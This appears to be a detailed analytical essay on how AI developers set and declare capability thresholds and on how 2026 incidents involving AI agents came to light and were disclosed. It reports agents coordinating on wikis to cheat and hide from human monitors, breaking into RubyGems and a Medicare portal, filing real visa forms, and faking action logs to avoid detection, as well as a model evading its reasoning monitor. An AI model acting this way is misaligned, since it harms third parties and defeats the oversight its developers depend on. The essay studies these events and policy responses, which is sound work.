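OpenAI made delusions part of its standard safety tests only after families had gone to court. Waiting that long would be too dangerous for some other risks, because the first real instance could be an epidemic. Since 2023, leading AI developers have therefore published policies built on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, set in advance, at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The company is supposed to act once a model could help cause the harm, even if nobody has used it that way and the risk is still speculative.

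### From a test to a safeguard

The process has four steps. Staff evaluate a model, someone judges what the results mean, the company declares which level the model has reached, and that level determines the safeguards. OpenAI went through all four in August and September 2026 with a model called Astra.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It has two levels, High and Critical. The Decoder explains that a High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development. An internal group advises OpenAI's management on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and management decides.

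A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

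By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence, which its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark in which models build attacks from known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so staff assembled 20 recent ones from V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI declared Astra Critical and released it two days later, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

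### Failing to rule out a danger

OpenAI applied extra safeguards for 25 days without having shown that Astra had the ability they guarded against. Test results often leave companies in this position.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A company could therefore say that the model had crossed a threshold of 5% or fallen short of one of 70%, but it could not tell whether the model had crossed a threshold of 50%.

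More attempts would narrow the range. If the model succeeded in 30 of 100, the range would be 21% to 40%, and the company could rule out 50%. But that estimate would apply only to this test, run in this way. AISI limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and performance was still rising at the limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced a higher success rate. On the other hand, the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

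Tests can also become too easy. The essay *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, a critique of "red lines" for AI, quotes Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations" for autonomy. When a model gets nearly everything right, its score no longer shows whether it is just below the threshold or far above it.

A company therefore needs a rule for doubtful cases. If it treats a danger threshold as crossed whenever it cannot rule that out, the people who want to release the model have to show that it is safe, which was NASA's usual rule before a launch. But such a declaration is weak evidence about the danger itself, because it may result from a more capable model or only from a test that has stopped working.

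### What the frameworks promise

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds:

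- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
- being trusted with so much access that a misaligned model could commit sabotage with catastrophic results;
- automating or dramatically accelerating research, above all AI research.

For each threshold, the policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations, for example if it has a highly capable model, is clearly ahead of all competitors, and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It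 now publishes a risk report every three to six months.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose about itself. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that nobody will keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

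According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but the second version of its framework, from April 2025, left room to release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced another rewrite in August 2026 because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

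Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches one. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, added a level for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale. It also extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

### Biology

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. They include software that checks users' requests and the model's answers and blocks dangerous content, as well as stronger protection against theft of the model. The threshold for requiring these safeguards was the ability to significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

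Anthropic did not claim to have shown that the model could do this. In its announcement of the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) looks back and describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

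OpenAI reasoned similarly. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching the High level for biology, and in July it gave that rating for the first time, to ChatGPT agent. The company defines this level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* quotes the same caveat from an OpenAI launch.

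The essay objects that public tests are mostly proxies, and that no clean measurement shows when models began to give novices real help. For example, the study in which models beat virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work shows that the models have expert knowledge, but not that a novice could use it to produce a virus.

How much this matters depends on what stops people from making such weapons. In the comments on the essay, one reader argued that the main obstacles to making chemical weapons are materials, specialized equipment and hands-on skill. He pointed out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had spent about $30 million on its chemical weapons factory. The author replied that the equipment costs only thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and that models could guide a novice through the work. A test of knowledge is a reasonable proxy for the risk if knowledge is the obstacle,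 but if the obstacle is practical skill, a model could score perfectly without making an attack much more likely.

No biological attack carried out with a model's help is publicly known, so both declarations came before any known attack of this kind. The absence of a known attack does not prove the declarations were right, since the safeguards may have stopped someone, the models may have been less useful than the companies feared, or nobody may have made a serious attempt.

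### Cyberattacks

In November 2025, by contrast, Anthropic reported cyberattacks that had already happened. Two months earlier, it had detected an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a small number of key decisions.

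OpenAI gave its first High cybersecurity rating in February 2026, to a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. This was about five months after Anthropic detected the campaign and three months after it told the public.

A critic noticed a possible reason for such a gap when OpenAI published the thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and pointed out that it required a model to automate the work. Models might help human hackers enormously before they could automate it. In the espionage campaign, people still chose the targets and made the main decisions, but the AI did most of the rest. The critic also expected people to notice small-scale misuse before any large-scale misuse, which seems to have been right for cyberattacks so far.

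In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company considered the model so "strikingly capable" at hacking that it limited access to a small group of trusted organizations. These included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and were supposed to use the model to secure critical software. AISI's tests support Anthropic's view of the model's hacking ability. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, and no model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

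No threshold in Anthropic's policy seems to have required this decision. None of the four current thresholds concerns cyberattacks by people, and the policy's changelog does not list the removal of such a threshold after the February rewrite. Anthropic's managers were therefore able to respond to a danger that the policy did not cover, but the policy would not require them to do so again.

The restriction could not stop criminals from using other models. On 11 May, Google reported that a criminal group had planned a large operation around a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool. The flaw let attackers bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. Google found evidence that the group had discovered the flaw with a language model, most likely neither Google's Gemini nor Mythos. Google stopped the operation before it did any damage, but the risk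 was already present because criminals were preparing an attack.

| Date | Domain | Event | Declaration or real instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Biology | Anthropic activates ASL-3 safeguards | Declaration |
| July 2025 | Biology | OpenAI gives its first High rating | Declaration |
| September 2025 | Cyberattacks | Anthropic detects hackers using Claude Code for espionage | Real instance |
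| February 2026 | Cyberattacks | OpenAI gives its first High rating | Declaration |
| April 2026 | Cyberattacks | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Precaution without a threshold |
| May 2026 | Cyberattacks | Google reports a criminal exploit developed with AI | Real instance, stopped in time |
| September 2026 | Cyberattacks | OpenAI gives its first Critical rating | Declaration |

The declarations came before any real instance in biology but after one in cybersecurity. In the cybersecurity case, however, the spies used Anthropic's model while OpenAI was rating its own, so the order does not show that OpenAI was late to recognize what its models could do. An earlier rating by OpenAI also would not have put any safeguards on Claude Code. The order does show that anyone who waited for a High rating before treating AI-run hacking as a present risk would have waited too long.

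A first attack is also easier to carry out in cybersecurity than in biology. A hacker needs a computer and can try again after each failure, whereas a biological attack also requires a laboratory. Thresholds may have come first in biology partly because attacks are harder to carry out, and not because the companies were better at predicting them.

### Whether a High rating required safeguards against misalignment

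OpenAI's first High rating for cybersecurity led to a dispute about what the company then had to do. Nolan (2026) writes in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that the rating is supposed to trigger protections. These include tighter security and safeguards against misuse by customers and against misalignment when the company uses the model internally on a large scale.

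Critics, including the watchdog group the Midas Project, argued in February that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without this last protection. They read the framework as requiring it for any model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the protection only if a model had High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy.

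OpenAI's reading is sensible as policy, since a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to do harm unnoticed. But the company seems to have used different standards of proof for the two conditions. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from end to end. For autonomy, it relied on the fact that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. If it had applied the precautionary standard to both, it would have needed to rule out that ability, and what it told Fortune does not show that it had.

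By July 2026 the two readings gave much the same result, because the models that attacked Hugging Face had operated independently for days and so appear to have met OpenAI's second condition as well. Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could still reply that a test is not a large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had focused on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and had not covered all other runs in which models used tools. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

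### Companies as judges of their own thresholds

A company that declares a threshold crossed usually makes its own work slower and more expensive. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development after a Critical rating until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the July break-in, several specialists told Nolan that the models involved seemed to have reached that level already. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, thought that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer directly. It later said that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical and that Astra had no part in the attack.

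The wording could support OpenAI's position. One of the two conditions for Critical requires attacks on flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnson acknowledged that the flaws used in July might not have been severe enough. But the other condition has no such requirement, and the agents had devised an attack on another company without step-by-step human direction. Whether they met that condition depends on what counts as a "novel" strategy and a "hardened" target, which OpenAI also decides.

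The way a company collects evidence can also favor one answer. A reader's comment below *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* describes how Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic asked 16 employees; 11 said no and five said probably or yes. Staff then followed up with only those five. Such follow-ups can correct overestimates of the model but not underestimates.

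Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how close these judgments can be. One way to meet it is for AI to help double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two otherwise would. In the policy's example, models normally improve ninefold in a year on a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had seen the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures, or about 76-fold in the policy's example. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

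Anthropic had revised the definition of that threshold one week earlier, on 8 July. The revision clarified that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if AI tools made that progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this difficult to define. That aim is reasonable, and a policy that nobody could correct would be worse. But the change made the threshold harder to reach when the company was close to it. Outsiders can see from the changelog that the definition changed, but they cannot easily tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or avoiding the threshold.

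On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The policy allows this because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. A declaration based on expectation is the earliest kind, and it avoids waiting for measurements that can show research has sped up only after the research has happened. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had admitted that it noticed one such acceleration only afterward.

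A declaration based on a forecast is also the hardest for outsiders to check. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing. The filing does not name the models or specify how much acceleration the company expects. It also does not specify what will follow, because Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy lists other measures for this threshold, such as comprehensive logs of AI development, but its plan for the company does not include a pause in releases.

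Early declarations also have drawbacks for users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits on Astra also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses. OpenAI expects its monitors to interrupt some harmless tasks by mistake, including tasks unrelated to security. It also estimates that monitoring its internal training and tests increases the computing power they use by about 20%.

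In return, the companies have built safeguards that they might otherwise have postponed. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop the filters it uses against biological and chemical weapons. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a step backward, since Astra can sometimes, when testers instruct it to, evade the software that monitors its reasoning.

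Filters and periods of restricted access seem justified even when the evidence is ambiguous, because a company can loosen them if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared. A long halt in development is much harder to justify when a company has only failed to rule out a danger, and it is also the step a company has the most reason to avoid. The vague wording of a threshold therefore matters most when the safeguard is burdensome. Anthropic could activate ASL-3 without settling whether its model had reached the threshold, because it considered the burden reasonable. OpenAI had far more at stake in July, when a Critical rating could have stopped its work on the models involved.

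## How outsiders and reporting laws bring incidents into the open

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, its security team had already documented one of its agents breaking into an Australian government website. Nine days later, the company told the agency that ran the site. That autumn, the public learned of several incidents from earlier in the year, many of them only because researchers, journalists or the owners of affected websites had looked for them.

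### Agents on public wikis

In late August 2026, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found that AI agents had taken over DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki that anyone could edit. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was evaluating used the pages to share ways to cheat, hack and hide from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page.

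Nolan puts the scale at more than 15,000 edits over about two months, while TechSpot puts it at around 18,000 posts over about six weeks.

OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in early September, and did not say when it had learned of it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not cover the claim about executives.

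The researchers also noticed that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. If staff stopped the agents because of what they saw there, somebody at the company knew by about mid-July. But the run could have ended for another reason, and an employee who saw the page may not have told the people who decide what to publish.

OpenAI said the episode was misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such behavior. The lack of a standard explains why a company might be unsure whether to publish, but it is a weaker excuse for not contacting the wiki's moderators, who were deleting the agents' pages by hand.

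Other volunteers then began searching, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they kept finding new sites. According to Fortune (2026), one was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July. Agents had also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, some about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents had requested one campus news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. Those requests left their queries for FBI crime data, and one user's access key, in a log that anyone could read.

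In a statement that Euronext carried, OpenAI said it was reviewing agent activity more broadly and had not found anything "matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That may have been accurate, but it did not cover smaller break-ins, including the Australian one that the company already knew about.

### RubyGems and Wikipedia

RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language, noticed an attack while it was happening. On 12 May 2026 a member of its security team announced that hundreds of packages were involved and that the service had stopped accepting new users. Nobody at RubyGems knew who was responsible.

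Four months later, three of the researchers who had investigated the wikis connected the attack to OpenAI. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) reviews their evidence. Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address, and the code looked as if a language model had written it. The packages also fetched the same kinds of files as the agents on the wikis, using similar tricks. This last point, which Willison found the most convincing, is the strongest evidence, because anyone can put "oai" in a name and many people now write code with AI.

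*OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of packages at 2,000. Many of them misused a documentation website to collect public data from British government sites, probably for a research task. Others tried to steal access keys through a flaw that RubyGems fixed in July, though it is not clear whether they succeeded. According to Constantin, OpenAI replied that the tasks were benign. That describes what OpenAI had asked the agents to do, but volunteers and staff still had to clean up afterward.

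The researchers wrote that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack. Willison saw two possible explanations: OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, or it knew and chose not to contact RubyGems. By mid-August, OpenAI had searched enough of its records to find a much less conspicuous break-in in Australia, which makes the first explanation less plausible. But in that search, OpenAI may have looked for signs that the RubyGems runs lacked.

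The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, searched its own records after the reports about other sites. It published the results on 5 October (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). OpenAI's agents had tried to use a citation tool and a note-taking tool to fetch data from other websites, and had made edits without the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots. Willison (2026) dates the first of these edits to 12 May, one day after the first test edits in the wiki case, and thinks the same group of agents probably carried out most of the activity. Wikimedia found no sign that agents had used its sites to coordinate or had stolen information from it.

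The agents also made millions of automated requests, which Wikimedia said might have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May. OpenAI had so far found no evidence of a link, according to RIA Novosti's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026).

Wikimedia complained about how much work the search had taken and pointed out that many websites could not afford one. On the day Wikimedia published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Even someone who agrees with Altman could object that the people harmed had no say and, in some cases, did not know what had happened to them.

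### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the best publicly documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November 2026 at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from those messages.

Early on 19 June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health agency and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not notice. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September.

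OpenAI's email, which ABC News later obtained, went to an address for tip-offs from the public. It reported a "security vulnerability" and said a model had used it to read parts of internal program files, list other files and create a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or personal information. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and spent several days checking that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

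The delay between the break-in and the prime minister's office was therefore about 92 days:

54 (at most, until OpenAI knew) + 29 (at least, until it told the agency) + 9 (until the warning reached the top) = 92

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). The 29-day delay is the hardest to defend, because OpenAI already knew which organization its agent had entered and how, and anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it. The government was partly responsible for its own nine-day delay, but OpenAI made that delay more likely by writing to a general inbox and reporting a flaw instead of an attack. A staff member who reads about a vulnerability checks whether it exists, but would probably call a manager after reading that a foreign company's AI had broken into a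 government system.

### Anthropic's visa applications

Anthropic found and reported that its own agents had taken unintended actions on government websites, but its 9 October post did not name the sites. Two people with knowledge of the incidents told The New York Times that one of the sites belonged to the State Department. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the newspaper's finding that agents had also sent a fake homicide tip to Philadelphia's police.

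*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents turned to the real visa site after practice versions failed to load. All 20 applications were incomplete. Officials had processed none of them by the time Anthropic discovered them, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026). The agents filed the applications in August, after Anthropic had announced its first three break-ins and begun to tighten its tests.

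| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the company knew | When the company spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | From May 2026, for six weeks to two months | Moderators in June; researchers in August | Weeks before the press report, by employees' accounts | Early September, after Reuters |
| RubyGems | May | RubyGems during the attack; researchers identified OpenAI in September | Not public | September, after the researchers' report |
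| Wikimedia | From 12 May | Wikimedia, after reports about other sites | Not public | By 7 October, about the outage |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September, to Services Australia |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic | Late September | 9 October |

Outsiders found the cases that had left traces in public records, such as a wiki's edit history or a package registry. The Medicare portal had no public log, and only a search of OpenAI's own records revealed the break-in there. Outside volunteers are therefore likely to find agents that post messages but miss those that quietly enter private systems, even though such break-ins can do more damage.

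### What outside evaluators may see and publish

An evaluator with access to a company's records could also find the quiet cases, but only if the company lets it look in the right place. The review of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research, for example, did not cover earlier incidents from training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Its three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and took no payment from the company.

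The RubyGems attack and the Medicare break-in happened before the week the investigators mainly studied, and the wiki activity had begun about two months before that week. When the investigators published their report on 26 August, OpenAI had known about the Medicare break-in for at least two weeks. Readers could not have learned of the break-in from the report, however carefully the investigators worked.

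Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected in a letter to OpenAI that the investigators had supervised access and did not see all of the models' output. He also noted that they could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis (Casar, 2026). The policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Nolan that the terms made a truly independent investigation impossible, and compared the work to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal thought groups like METR have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing access.

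There is no sign that OpenAI softened this report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it, and the report contains plenty that is embarrassing to the company. The problem was the choice of what to investigate, which a company can control without editing the report.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced longer arrangements.

| | Anthropic, 15 October 2026 | OpenAI, mid-November 2026 |
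|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff members | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access and scope | Similar to an employee's | A scope agreed with each group |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | The groups publish independently |
| What the company can still do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot send its examiners away because they work for the government, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

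Employee-like access is more useful than a fixed scope for discovering an incident that nobody outside the company has heard of. An evaluator who can read internal reports might find something like OpenAI's August record of the Medicare break-in. An evaluator who has agreed to test a particular monitoring system might do that well and never see the record. A fixed scope can still work well for checking a specific claim, and it lets four groups with different skills work on different problems.

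Neither company has to wait for its evaluators to find something, since merely preparing for METR's review led Anthropic to its January break-in.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees usually learn of an incident before any evaluator does. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to an Associated Press report that month, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

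The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct and gives media leaks as an example. METR is a third party, but OpenAI had invited it in, so the dispute is about what the researchers had permission to share and how. Without the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether the three broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI used the rule against people it found inconvenient. Either way, other employees now have a reason to check with a lawyer before they answer an evaluator's question, which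 can slow the discovery of the next incident.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects whistleblowers whose job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a problem to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

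SB 53's list of people to whom employees can report with protection does not include outside evaluators or journalists. The law would give little help to employees who told Reuters about the wiki, or to a researcher who gave METR more than the company allowed, though California's general laws against retaliation might protect them. They could have taken the information to the attorney general with much less risk, but only if an incident like the wiki counts as a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, which is doubtful.

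### What the reporting laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds deadlines that depend on the type of harm. California's reporting law has been in effect since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

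| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
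| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

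Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028.

In each case, the reporting period begins when the company learns of the incident. A deadline can speed up disclosure, but it doesn't help anyone find an incident. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed until August, so no deadline would have applied during those months. A strict deadline could also discourage a company from searching its old records, because each discovery creates a duty to report. This isn't inevitable, since OpenAI and Anthropic both searched theirs in 2026, but both were under heavy public pressure.

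The reports also do not go to the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes this about the European rules. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymized annual summary. None of these rules requires the developer to tell the organization whose systems its model entered.

### A break-in with no proven harm

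Suppose a developer finds in its logs that a model being tested broke into another company's server, read some files and left. The server's owner noticed nothing, and nobody can show any harm.

Three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: theft of a model or loss of control that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through acts such as a cyberattack that no person meaningfully supervises. The July attack on Hugging Face looks much like such a cyberattack, since OpenAI itself wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed", but the known damage was far below those thresholds.

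The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer outside a test designed to produce such deception. It does not require injury, but the deception must help the model get around controls or monitoring and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The simple break-in would not qualify. The July attack might, because Casar's letter cites the investigators' finding that agents faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs to avoid detection. The test measured hacking and was not designed to make agents deceive OpenAI. The company could still argue that the deception did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

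The founder of the Midas Project told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. He is probably right about the wiki and the Medicare portal, but it is less certain that he is right about Hugging Face. Whether the laws covered that case made little difference, because OpenAI disclosed its role two days after it began stopping the agents. A legal deadline would have mattered more in the cases OpenAI kept quiet about.

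European law is less clear about a simple break-in. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, including serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches suggests that an intrusion alone can qualify, but a company could argue that reading a few files is not serious. It could also argue that the Act does not apply, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market.

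That argument is limited because the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a court would have to decide whether a test that reached the real internet by accident counts as such testing. The exclusion also does not cover models already on sale. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) noted that OpenAI's July attack involved a combination of models, only some of which were unreleased.

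A clear duty to report could have made OpenAI report the Medicare case sooner. If the duty had begun when the case was first on record internally, New York's rule would have required a report by 15 August, the European rule for cybersecurity breaches by 17 August and California's by 27 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. But a report to California's emergency office would not have led to a fix for the flaw in an Australian website unless somebody at that office had passed it on.

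OpenAI reported the wiki episode to the European Commission, although according to The Next Web, a dormant wiki full of agents' messages fits none of the code's categories cleanly. The Commission confirmed to journalists on 7 September that it had received the report but would not say when. A company unsure whether it has to report may prefer to do so, particularly if the report stays confidential and the possible fine is 3% of its revenue.

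Whether an event meets the legal definition can also affect a company's own risk assessments. In its governance framework, OpenAI lists investigations of serious incidents and critical safety incidents among the sources for these assessments. An event outside those definitions can still influence an assessment, but only if someone decides to include it.

### What officials asked for and what they got

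Members of Congress wrote to OpenAI within ten days of its July disclosure. On 31 July, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked for a briefing, concerned that the company had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. On 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their logs. A letter from Casar's office (2026) gave OpenAI until 24 August to explain, among other things, when its agent had begun trying to get out of the test.

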